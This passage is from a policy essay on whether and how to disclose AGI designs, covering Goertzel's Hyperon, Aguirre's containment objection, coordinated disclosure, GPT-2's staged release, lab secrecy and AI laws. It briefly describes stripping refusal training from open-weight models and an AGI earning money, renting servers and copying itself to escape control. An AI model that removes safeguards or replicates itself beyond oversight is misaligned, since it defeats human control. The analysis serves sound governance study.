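Goertzel found the claim about random minds plausible and doubted the rest. Human values have changed repeatedly, which suggested to him that they are robust. He thought a sudden takeoff was possible, but only after AGI had advanced fairly gradually to the point where it obviously matched a highly intelligent human. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe, partly because nobody can state "friendly to humans" as a precise goal. He proposed building simple systems, such as artificial toddlers and video-game characters, studying how they behave, and developing a theory of AGI ethics from the results. Humanity could then decide together whether to continue or pause.

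Goertzel's argument supports experimenting more than it supports publishing. He says that responsible development means proceeding "carefully and openly", but most of his reasons would apply equally to a careful private laboratory. He also says that he worries far more about malicious people using early AGIs for destruction than about a sudden takeoff, and publishing the designs would make such misuse easier.

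Goertzel has continued to publish. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) introduced Hyperon, which replaces most of OpenCog's software but keeps similar principles. It combines neural networks with logical reasoning and evolutionary learning, in which the system generates candidate programs and keeps those that do well. These parts share one large network of stored knowledge, called the Atomspace. Another paper, *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, 2025), appeared in the proceedings of that year's AGI conference. Robotics & Automation News reported that his SingularityNET Foundation and its partners then unveiled a first alpha version at Web Summit in Lisbon. According to IT Brief UK, it includes an improved Atomspace and a programming language called MeTTa. OpenCog describes the older project's core as "active, stable and supported" as of 2025.

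None of this has produced human-level AGI. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, a response to recent proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI, Goertzel says Hyperon now has the infrastructure to run all its methods on networks of powerful machines. He also says he is increasingly optimistic that it will soon outperform large companies' language models in some practical ways. Eighteen years of open work have caused no catastrophe, but that may be because the designs weren't good enough. The record shows that someone can publish unfinished AGI designs for years without obvious harm, though it gives little guidance about publishing a finished one.

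AI agents may make even old papers more useful to someone trying to build an AGI. Goertzel (2026) reports in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* that many people he met at the AGI-26 conference in San Francisco were giving published papers, including his own, to groups of AI agents and asking them to combine the ideas into a working AGI. Producing code this way is much easier than producing an AGI, but an author who publishes equations and withholds the program can no longer assume that only a skilled programmer could write the missing code.

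### Aguirre's objection and the answer to it

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that nobody could contain an AGI once it was widely available. He starts with what happens when companies release a model's weights. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can use the same kind of training to remove the refusals. Users produced "uncensored" versions soon after each release of Meta's Llama models, and doing this for Llama 2 cost about $200 in server fees.

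An AGI without such restraints would give criminals and hostile states expert help with weapons. Aguirre is more afraid that it would act for itself. It could earn money, rent servers, copy itself and improve the copies, and he compares it to an invasive species that people cannot eradicate once it spreads. He does not think other people's AGIs would restore the balance. The United States and its allies already have excellent virologists and weapons physicists, so giving everyone the same expertise would mostly help their enemies.

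Goertzel agrees with part of this. He calls ordinary open weights "trivially forkable", meaning anyone can copy the model, strip out its safety training and run it alone. He proposes running Hyperon as a network across many people's computers through ASI:Chain, a blockchain system. Hyperon would depend on a shared model of the world that all the participants keep updating. Someone who copied the code would get a snapshot without the network, and would fall further behind as the network improved. Participants could also inspect the steps of Hyperon's logical reasoning, which is difficult with a large neural network.

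He acknowledges that a group with an AGI one-tenth as capable as the network might still be able to make a devastating bioweapon. He also acknowledges that a government might rebuild enough of the network's advantages for itself, and that rich participants might take over its governance. These are serious weaknesses, and nobody has yet tried his answer with an actual AGI.

Supporters of openness have another answer that does not depend on Hyperon. Aguirre says that theft or a leak would have the same result as a deliberate release, and that an AGI might even escape by copying itself. If so, a company that keeps its weights private only postpones the problem. Aguirre accepts this and concludes that nobody should build AGI until they can keep it under control, so his objection applies to closed laboratories as well as open ones.

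It applies less directly to a design, because a design may be wrong, whereas released weights are a working system. A design also has no safety training for a user to remove, so the $200 figure doesn't apply to it. Its reader has to write the software and usually pay for the training, which rules out most people and takes the rest some time. Others could use that time to look for flaws in the design or prepare for what it might produce.

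However, a builder can leave out any safeguard the author recommends. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a Dr Good, whose team works out how to build a superintelligence but waits until it has done the safety work. Meanwhile, the team posts its plans online. A Dr Amoral downloads them, puts them on his supercomputer and switches it on. Dr Good's caution makes no difference, because even without any model weights, the least careful reader can use the plans before the safety work is done.

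The protection given by the missing weights depends on how much they cost to replace. If a design needs an enormous data centre, very few readers could afford to act as Dr Amoral. Goertzel, however, intends Hyperon to run on ordinary machines, and argues that this would prevent governments from restricting AGI by watching large data centres. If he is right, it would also remove much of the cost that makes a published design safer than published weights. His network would not restore that protection, because anyone who understood the papers could build a separate system without joining the network.

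## The case for disclosing in stages

Posting a design openly gives it to careful and careless readers at the same time. Supporters of staged disclosure want careful readers to have it first, so that they can check it and prepare. The idea comes mostly from computer security, where researchers routinely handle dangerous information that will eventually become public.

### How coordinated disclosure works

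The details of a software flaw help attackers to break in, but they also help the vendor, the company or project that maintains the software, to fix it. Coordinated disclosure gives the vendor a head start. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the usual sequence. A researcher finds the flaw and reports it privately to the vendor. The vendor checks the report, decides how urgent it is, then writes and tests a patch. The vendor and the researcher then tell the public, and users install the patch.

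If the vendor doesn't answer, or the flaw affects several vendors' products, the researcher can bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC. According to the centre's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, it tries to verify each report but turns down some valid ones for lack of time. It starts planning publication 45 days after it first tries to reach the vendor, unless it has agreed another date with the researcher.

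Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, gives a vendor 90 days to release a patch after the team reports a flaw (Google Project Zero, 2019). The team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, or at the deadline if the vendor hasn't released one. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team also publishes the names of the vendor and product, and the date the 90 days run out, within about a week of reporting a flaw.

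The deadline pressures a vendor that could repair the flaw but might put it off. Waiting is also risky because somebody else could find the same flaw. CERT/CC warns that long waits make leaks more likely, and it advises researchers to speed up disclosure if attackers are already using the flaw.

### The same steps with an AGI design

An AGI design isn't a flaw in anyone's product, so there is no vendor to notify. The author could instead tell a leading laboratory, a government or some independent safety researchers. But a vendor gains little from a bug report beyond the chance to fix the bug, whereas a laboratory or government could use a working design to build the AGI. Independent researchers may be less tempted to build it, but they also have less power to protect anyone.

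For AGI, the equivalent of a software patch would be a reliable way to control the finished system, and the design's author may not have one. Even if someone invented one, a careless builder like Scott Alexander's Dr Amoral could leave it out. Users of ordinary software often get patches automatically, but an AGI safeguard would spread that easily only if the system needed it to work or cost less to run with it, because careless builders would then have their own reasons to keep it.

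Some designs fit the software model much better. If the design is a program that makes a company's existing language model plan, remember and rewrite its own instructions, the company is in much the same position as a software vendor. It can test the program privately, train the model to refuse to run it and close the accounts of people who try. Ninety days might well be enough for that. But if the program also works with a model whose weights anyone can download, the company can protect only its own service.

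### Ninety days or never

For most other designs, it is unclear when the waiting period should end. A long exchange on LessWrong discussed this problem, mainly through a biological example. One participant, who opposes secrecy, thought people should handle dangerous discoveries as security researchers handle software flaws. Another asked what an expert should do after finding an easy way for anyone to start a new pandemic. The first proposed telling the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and waiting for its permission to publish. If the agency refused to discuss the matter seriously, the participant suggested a 90-day wait as a starting point.

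The questioner then supposed the CDC would reply that its staff had worked on pandemic defence for decades, would not finish soon and had no way to keep ordinary equipment from the wrong people. The questioner asked why the expert would then publish after 90 days, or ever. The opponent of secrecy eventually conceded that the wait might last decades.

The questioner has the better argument. A deadline can hurry a vendor that has a patch to write, but not an agency that has no idea how to solve the problem. The questioner also accepted telling the public that such research exists and why it matters, and objected only to publishing the instructions. Such a warning could win money for defences and support for regulation without helping anyone to cause a pandemic.

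The opponent of secrecy had a stronger point about AI, that a government with sole control of powerful language models could use them to manipulate public opinion. A deadline would at least limit how long the first recipient kept its advantage. But the author could also reduce this risk by telling several recipients who don't trust one another, which would still keep the design off the open internet.

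### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The 90-day disclosure period suits software because of particular conditions in that field. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned AI researchers not to assume that the same conditions hold in theirs. They asked what determines whether publishing research gives more help to people who want to misuse it or to people who want to prevent misuse.

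Attackers gain little from a disclosure if they would have found the knowledge anyway or can't use it. The same is true of defenders, but their gain also depends on how many people start looking for a defence, whether an effective one exists, and how easily it spreads. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He admitted that nothing simpler than replacing the whole system would fully fix the weakness, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because the blueprint of a uranium-enrichment centrifuge helps someone who wants a bomb but not someone who wants to build a better bunker.

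Shevlane and Dafoe wrote mainly about deliberate misuse. In an appendix, they suggest that the framework can also cover accidents, with negligent users in place of attackers. Assessing an AGI design requires this extension because someone could build an AGI and lose control of it without intending harm. The table applies each factor to a design that works.

| Factor | Software flaw | Working AGI design |
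|---|---|---|
| Would attackers or careless builders have it anyway? | Often, because flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries | Probably, if it combines published ideas; probably not soon, if it rests on a rare insight |
| Can they use it? | Often, especially with ready-made attack code | Few can use an idea; many can use code that runs cheaply |
| Would defenders have it anyway? | Perhaps not, since a vendor may not know about that flaw | Large laboratories are the likeliest to find it, though they may also want to build it |
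| Will more people work on a defence? | The vendor's engineers, who may be enough | Only if people believe the design works |
| Does a good defence exist? | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Nobody knows |
| Does the defence spread? | Often by automatic update | Only if every builder adopts it |

The first two factors work together. Shevlane and Dafoe say that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. If an AGI design needs an expensive data centre, that zone might contain well-funded start-ups and some governments. If the code is cheap to run, the zone would also include hobbyists. If the design depends on a very rare insight, it would include the leading laboratories too, since even they would not have found it.

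Authors often argue that somebody else will soon publish the same design. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set this argument aside and ask what they would want the whole field to do. That is a good test for a shared rule, because people who assume that others will post a dangerous design anyway make the unilateralist's curse worse. It is less convincing as advice to a single author whose restraint nobody else will copy, because if a rival's paper is coming out next week, withholding the design protects people for only a week.

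Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They did not count benefits outside security, such as economic growth or public scrutiny of laboratories. The case against publishing an AGI design rests mostly on the bottom two rows of the table. If a dependable defence existed and builders had good reason to adopt it, publishing could be reasonable even if many people could use the design.

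### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI began releasing GPT-2, a language model, in stages in February 2019. It published a paper and a small version of the model, but held back the trained weights of the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news, product reviews and online comments. OpenAI called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. According to Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, it released the larger versions over nine months so that it could see how people used the smaller ones and revise its estimate of the risk.

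Many researchers disliked the plan. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton's suggestion that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt a version of GPT-2 and published it to show that a malicious group could do the same. One, Aaron Gokaslan, also complained that OpenAI was waiting several months, when the delay before disclosing a software flaw was often about one month. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, at first said such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he said they were dangerous, and that this was a reason to release them so that researchers could prepare defences.

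A team at the University of Washington built a model called Grover to write fake news, hoping to learn how to detect it. The team published the code, gave the larger weights to researchers who emailed to request them, and released those weights to everyone several months later. The team also found that when it used its detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to catch. A forger with a copy of the detector could therefore use it to choose the most convincing fakes.

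Some later judgements were more favourable to OpenAI. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the critics had relied too heavily on comparisons with computer security, because the public's tendency to trust what it reads can't be patched like a software flaw. A few years after the release, Wasil and colleagues commended laboratories that had used staged release. The Brown students had proved that skilled people could rebuild the model, but the delay may still have stopped others. It is hard to say how much harm it prevented, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much.

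GPT-2's staged release is a poor precedent for an AGI design, because OpenAI had the same system in several sizes and could publish the weakest first, while a design on paper has no weaker version. The author could release a prototype that handles only toy problems, but if it contains the full algorithm, a reader with more computing power can scale it up. Disclosing in stages would therefore require holding back the method itself, whereas OpenAI held back weights that were expensive to reproduce.

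### Review before publication in biology

Biologists have let outsiders check a paper for hazards before publication. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which has up to 25 members from fields such as microbiology, public health and national defence. In 2011 the board reviewed a paper submitted to the journal *Science* about how H5N1 bird flu could spread between mammals. It recommended removing important details from the methods, in case someone used them to start a pandemic. Leading H5N1 researchers also agreed to pause this kind of work for about a year while scientists and officials assessed the risks and wrote new safety standards. *Science* eventually published the paper, and the research resumed.

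Wasil and colleagues think the dispute created a useful delay. But they point out that the board can only advise and that US rules require a review only when certain government agencies fund the research. Some scientists have said they would have published a paper even if the board had objected. Someone who writes an AGI design is even harder to restrain, because they may have no funder and do not need a journal.

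Another case was closer to coordinated disclosure. Scientists who had found a new and highly lethal toxin left its genetic sequence out of their first paper and shared the sequence with colleagues to help them quickly develop an antitoxin. This worked as a disclosure plan because the scientists knew what defence was needed and who could make it, whereas someone with an AGI design may not know either of these things.

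### Evidence without the method

An author may be able to show that a design works without revealing how it works. Navaie (2026) proposes a four-level disclosure ladder in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that separates evidence for a claim from the capability behind it. Navaie compares this to drug companies publishing trial protocols and data on side effects but not how they make the drug. The ladder is for safety research, but an author could adapt it to an AGI design.

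Suppose an author has invented a learning algorithm and built a small prototype. She says the prototype learns unfamiliar video games with a tenth of the practice existing systems need, and she expects a larger version to become an AGI.

| Level | What Navaie's ladder releases | What the author would release |
|---|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data, the test procedure and overall results | The algorithm and prototype, which anyone could then enlarge |
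| L1: public with redactions | The same material without the dangerous details, and a record of why they are missing | Scores, failures and the list of games, but not the algorithm |
| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who accept conditions | The prototype, to two evaluators who choose new games for it |
| L3: delayed release | A notice that restricted work exists, and the work itself once the risk falls or protections exist | A public notice now, and the algorithm later if it becomes safe to release |

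She would do best to start with L2. Without reading the algorithm, the evaluators could pick games she had never seen, disconnect the computer from the internet so that she could not secretly use another company's model, and count how much practice the prototype needed. If the claim held up, she could publish the scores and the evaluators' verdict at L1. If it didn't, she would have learned of her mistake without exposing the method.

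A good result would show only that the prototype learns games quickly, not that a larger version would become an AGI, which nobody could test without building one. An author who has only a written design is worse off, because she has no results to publish separately from the method. She has to explain the design to convince a reader that it would work.

Evidence that a method works can be hazardous too. If respected evaluators confirmed a tenfold improvement, rival teams would know it was possible and might start searching for the method. Project Zero takes a smaller risk when it announces that a product has a flaw, because the vendor is already working on the fix.

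Navaie also proposes that a committee decide what to withhold. Its members would be the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside expert. They would have to write down who might misuse the material, how likely and how serious the harm would be, whether redaction or restricted access could reduce it, which level of the ladder they had chosen, and a date or condition for reconsidering. They would sign a public record of the restriction, and anyone could challenge the restriction before a new committee, at least half of whose members had not taken part in the original decision.

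The date for reconsidering largely settles the LessWrong dispute. After 90 days the committee could check again whether a defence existed, and keep the design private if none did. The author could not cite a vague danger to justify permanent secrecy, because she would have to defend her reasons to new people. The committee might not be independent, though, because an author working alone would have to recruit its members herself.

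### Who would do the reviewing

Wasil and colleagues want AI laboratories to set up permanent review boards. Each board would have at least one member from the laboratory's technical safety, governance and security teams. It could recommend publishing a paper, withholding it or removing parts of it, and each laboratory would decide whether the recommendation was binding. Most papers would need no further review once the board had read the abstract. At the rate laboratories were then publishing, Wasil and colleagues expected only three to ten major decisions to need a full review. They admit that employees may be afraid to oppose a release their bosses want.

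Wasil and colleagues also propose a questionnaire, in which researchers suppose that the release has led to a catastrophe, such as 1,000 deaths or a billion dollars in losses, and explain what could have happened. If they can tell a fairly plausible story, they should consider other ways to release the work. An author working alone could do this exercise in an afternoon, but he might still persuade himself to dismiss the answer. Wasil and colleagues also warn that people may fill in the form as a formality or use it to justify a decision they have already made.

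Their third proposal lets researchers delay a paper without losing all the credit. Researchers would put a dated copy in a private, encrypted repository and publish it when another team published much the same finding, or after a set time. Robert Hooke did something similar in the 17th century when he announced his law of springs as an anagram. A modern author can publish a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file. Nobody can recover the file from the string, but once the author reveals the file, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the file existed when the hash was published.

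It makes sense to delay publishing an AGI design until another team has published a similar one, because the author's paper would then reveal much less. Someone would still have to judge whether the two designs were similar enough, and a clearer second paper could help builders who had not understood the first. Waiting would also not help if the other team built the system in secret.

Many AI researchers seemed open to some kind of review. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*) contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Of those asked, 59% agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review (20% strongly and 39% somewhat). In the survey, this meant a strong norm or policy of serious, informed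 discussion about the ethics of publishing, so those who agreed were not necessarily endorsing a board that could block papers. The answers are also seven years old, and respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities.

In the same survey, 84% said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, while 22% said they must always share the trained model. Sharing the methods but not the model suits a system like GPT-2, where the weights are the expensive part. But for an AGI design, even a high-level description could reveal the important idea.

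An outside author would need an organisation that accepts designs from strangers, keeps them confidential and has the expertise to judge them. It is unclear whether any organisation does this today. CERT/CC takes reports of software flaws, and the biosecurity board deals with biology. Wasil and colleagues propose boards that would review a laboratory's own work, although they suggest that an outside organisation could run one in future. On LessWrong, the opponent of secrecy did not know which US agency was responsible for AI risks and guessed the National Security Agency. Forum users sometimes suggest writing to AI safety organisations, but these may not have agreed to assess designs or keep them secret.

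Running such a service would be difficult. If one in 10,000 submitted designs worked and each design took two hours to read, reviewers would spend 20,000 hours, or about ten years of one person's full-time work, for every working design they found. Their files would also attract thieves, especially if the reviewers marked which designs looked promising. They could save time by reading only designs that came with a working prototype, but that would encourage authors to build and run systems they might not be able to control.

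## What laboratories publish and what the law requires

Unlike outside authors, researchers at leading AI laboratories have several colleagues who can review an AGI design, and they increasingly need those colleagues' permission to publish. The reviewers protect the company's interests as well as the public's, and outsiders often can't tell which reason led them to hold a paper back. Lawmakers have focused on companies that train very large models and have mostly not regulated people who write papers.

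### DeepMind's embargo

Google DeepMind became known for publishing breakthroughs such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former research scientists, that the laboratory had made publishing harder. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), it had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that made Google's Gemini model look worse than its rivals. One current researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today.

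DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing (Nolan 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Hassabis has since said that commercial pressure prevents companies from sharing some things as openly as before, which he called a shame but understandable (Albergotti 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*).

The change began before 2025. In 2023, FOX Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* relayed a report that Google would publish AI papers only after it had a chance to use the findings in its products. In 2024, Albergotti's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation* reported that top AI companies were asking employees to keep their results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing.

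Employees who leave these companies still take knowledge with them. Nolan cites figures from the data company Zeki showing that in mid-2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. A quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic. People at top laboratories have told Albergotti that staff move between companies so quickly that the laboratories might as well publish. Hassabis disagrees, and thinks the retreat from open research is slowing AI down.

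They may both be right, because ideas can spread quickly among a few companies that hire one another's staff and still take years to reach anyone else. Someone working alone on an AGI design can therefore miss what the laboratories know even after searching the literature thoroughly.

### Three reasons for the same silence

OpenAI and Anthropic have defended secrecy on safety grounds. In 2023 OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever said the company had been wrong to share its research so widely, because AGI would be too powerful to give away. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* explains that the company generally does not publish capabilities research because it does not want to speed up progress in AI.

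A laboratory that finds a way to train models at half the cost might keep the method secret to stay ahead of its rivals, or because cheaper training would bring dangerous systems sooner. If the method failed on larger models, the laboratory might keep quiet out of embarrassment. An outsider would see no paper in any of these cases.

A laboratory can also have more than one motive for restricting a model. Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small group of partners in 2026 because the model could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, lists other possible reasons, including a shortage of computing power and the wish to stop Chinese companies from copying the model. The safety reason may be sincere even if the others also played a part.

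Some signs can help an outsider to guess which motive matters most.

| Motive | What the laboratory withholds | What would end the silence | Who might see the work anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial advantage | Methods that rivals could copy, dangerous or not | A product launch, or a rival publishing the same thing | Business partners under contract |
| Safety | Anything that would help people build or misuse a dangerous system, even if it has no commercial value | A working defence, or evidence that the danger was overstated | Vetted outsiders, perhaps including rivals' safety teams |
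| Embarrassment | Bad results, while similar good ones appear | A better result, or a leak | As few people as possible |

By these signs, DeepMind's embargo looks commercial. Six months gives Google time to use a finding, but there is no reason to expect a hazard to disappear in that time. DeepMind's reported reluctance to publish results favorable to Gemini's rivals looks more like embarrassment. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The reason for this is harder to classify, because DeepMind could have wanted to keep the weaknesses from attackers or to avoid a public quarrel.

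Anthropic's early behaviour gives some support to its safety explanation. The company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. In doing so, it probably gave up some of the attention that ChatGPT received later that year. This choice is weaker evidence about Anthropic today, because the company now sells its models and profits from keeping its methods secret.

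In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on how well each OpenAI model predicts the next piece of text in a fixed sample of the company's own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that laboratories usually treat such figures as trade secrets. Lower scores are better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives GPT-3.5 a score of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and says a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. He wants laboratories to agree not to go below a certain score until they can monitor such models better.

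Pachocki acknowledges that the figures help competitors, but says the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. His acknowledgment makes his safety motive more believable, although the figures also advertise OpenAI's progress. He revealed how good the models are without explaining how to build them.

### What laboratories disclose instead

Most leading laboratories now publish information about what their models can do but withhold the architecture, training data and training methods. Their system cards (also called model cards) describe a model's tests and safeguards, and some laboratories also publish longer risk reports. According to News' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the most advanced models are the least transparent, with little disclosure about their training.

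DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, has disclosed more. It released the weights of its V3 and R1 models along with technical reports that explain their architecture and much of their training, though not the data. Meta also released the weights of its Llama models, but its model card for Llama 4 was brief. CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products* reported, citing current and former employees, that Meta had sidelined its fundamental research unit in favour of product work.

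Laboratories can be late in publishing even safety documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a public "preview" in March 2025 without a model card. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) describes the dispute that followed. Google published a six-page card three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking promises it had made at an international summit in 2024. Google had agreed there to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside bodies had helped test them. The lawmakers complained that the card lacked any substantive detail about outside tests.

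Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. The two sides also disagreed about when a release happens. Google had said it would publish the full report with the final version, while the lawmakers wanted the duty to begin as soon as the public could use a model. The lawmakers had the better argument, because people can misuse a preview as easily as a final version. It is less clear why the model card was late. Commercial secrecy is a poor explanation, because a model card need not reveal trade secrets, but Google may have been in a hurry.

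Published risk reports can also depend on evidence that readers never see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's own tests and its monitoring for signs that AI research was speeding up.

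Anthropic has since given METR much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space and access to internal systems, but they aren't allowed to see the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted material.

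This right to object could help outsiders greatly if evaluators feel free to use it, because someone who has seen the missing passage can judge whether the redaction protects a secret or a reputation. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, had earlier investigated an incident at OpenAI. They stood by their findings, but acknowledged that when they drafted and redacted their report, they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators.

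In *New Survey*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in June 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues found that 98% of respondents agreed that AGI laboratories should check research for potential harms before publishing it. GovAI had invited 92 experts from laboratories, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. The researchers chose whom to invite, so the sample may not represent the wider field. In a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers by Zhang and colleagues, only 59% supported pre-publication review.

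The GovAI respondents endorsed a review for harm. Their answers do not support also considering whether a paper would help a competitor, as DeepMind's process reportedly does. The respondents also did not have to say who should do the reviewing, or what a laboratory should do when it finds a harm.

### Laws for large models

The EU AI Act imposes most of its duties on "providers", who develop an AI system or a general-purpose AI model and supply it in the European Union. A provider can be a private individual, and giving the model away for free does not remove the duties. An author who posts only a paper has no duties under the Act, because a written design is neither a system nor a model and the Act excludes research and development before a release.

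Posting trained weights could change this. A hobbyist might still be exempt, because the Act regulates models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, but a start-up probably would not be. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and summarise their training data, although the Act relaxes some duties for open models. Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them for safety and report incidents. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model because of its capabilities.

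California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses size alone to define its coverage, which includes anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A single chip doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second would need about 8,000 years to do that many. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also targets large developers of such models. An author who only writes a design falls outside both laws. The *Shall we bite the apple?* programmer would also fall outside them if he built his AGI and it needed as little computing power as he hopes, even though it might be more dangerous than the models these laws cover.

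SB 53 addresses the kind of dispute that arose over Gemini. A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model, and deployment generally means making the model available for others to use. A public preview would probably count as deployment unless the company could show that the preview's main purpose was to evaluate the model. The developer may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but not merely because the information is embarrassing. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those protections allow.

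### Export rules and secret patents

The US Export Administration Regulations restrict the transfer of some technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals, but they generally exempt unclassified technology and software that anyone can obtain and pass on freely. Posting a design on a public website is enough to qualify. Van Derven's blueprint may not qualify, because he published it with an "export restriction" of his own, and the exemption is for material without limits on further distribution.

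An author who discloses a design in stages has less protection. If she emails an unpublished design to a safety researcher in another country, she is exporting technology, and the exemption may not apply unless she is sending it to a journal or conference for publication. Most AI research would not need an export licence anyway, except for embargoed countries and certain prohibited recipients or uses. Still, the rules give her a reason to publish the design openly even when it would be safer to show it to only a few people.

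Despite the exemption, the government still controls some published encryption software, as well as published files that a 3D printer can turn directly into a gun. Officials could try to add AGI code to these exceptions, but they would first have to define it.

The government can act more easily against a system that a company runs on its own computers. Sherwood News reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone.

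Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret if disclosing it would harm national security. A careful author who files for a patent before publishing could therefore be barred from publishing, while one who posts the design immediately avoids this risk.

### The Progressive case

In 1979 the US government persuaded a court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, the journalist who wrote it, had used public sources and interviews to work out how the bomb operates. He wanted to show that official secrecy was preventing a proper debate about nuclear weapons. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even if that person has never seen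 a classified document.

The magazine relied on the First Amendment, which makes it extremely difficult for the government to stop a publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. Judge Robert Warren thought this case was different because Morland's article contained technical information, while the Pentagon Papers were historical, and because Congress had specifically authorised courts to restrain this kind of disclosure.

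Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would still need scientists, materials and a large industrial programme to build the bomb. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country do so sooner. He also reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would damage an important freedom, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war. He called this a "disparity of risk" and in March 1979 blocked publication of the technical passages.

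The ban lasted about six months. Other people had begun piecing together the same information, and in September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, about bomb design. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

The appeals court never ruled on Warren's decision, so the case did not settle whether the Constitution allows the government to suppress a design that someone has worked out from public information. The case is also a weak precedent for AI because Warren relied on a law about nuclear weapons, and Congress has passed no equivalent for AI. Without one, the government would have to persuade a judge that publishing an AGI design would cause grave and immediate harm, which would be hard if nobody had tested the design.

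A lawsuit can also make the information more dangerous. By asking for the ban, the government effectively confirmed that Morland had got important parts right. Suing over one AGI design out of the thousands that people might post would tell everyone which one to study.

Courts have been more willing to allow lawsuits after publication, but only in narrow circumstances. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals. Someone who publishes an AGI design in the hope of criticism or scientific credit does not intend to help criminals.

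### Proposals to ban algorithm research

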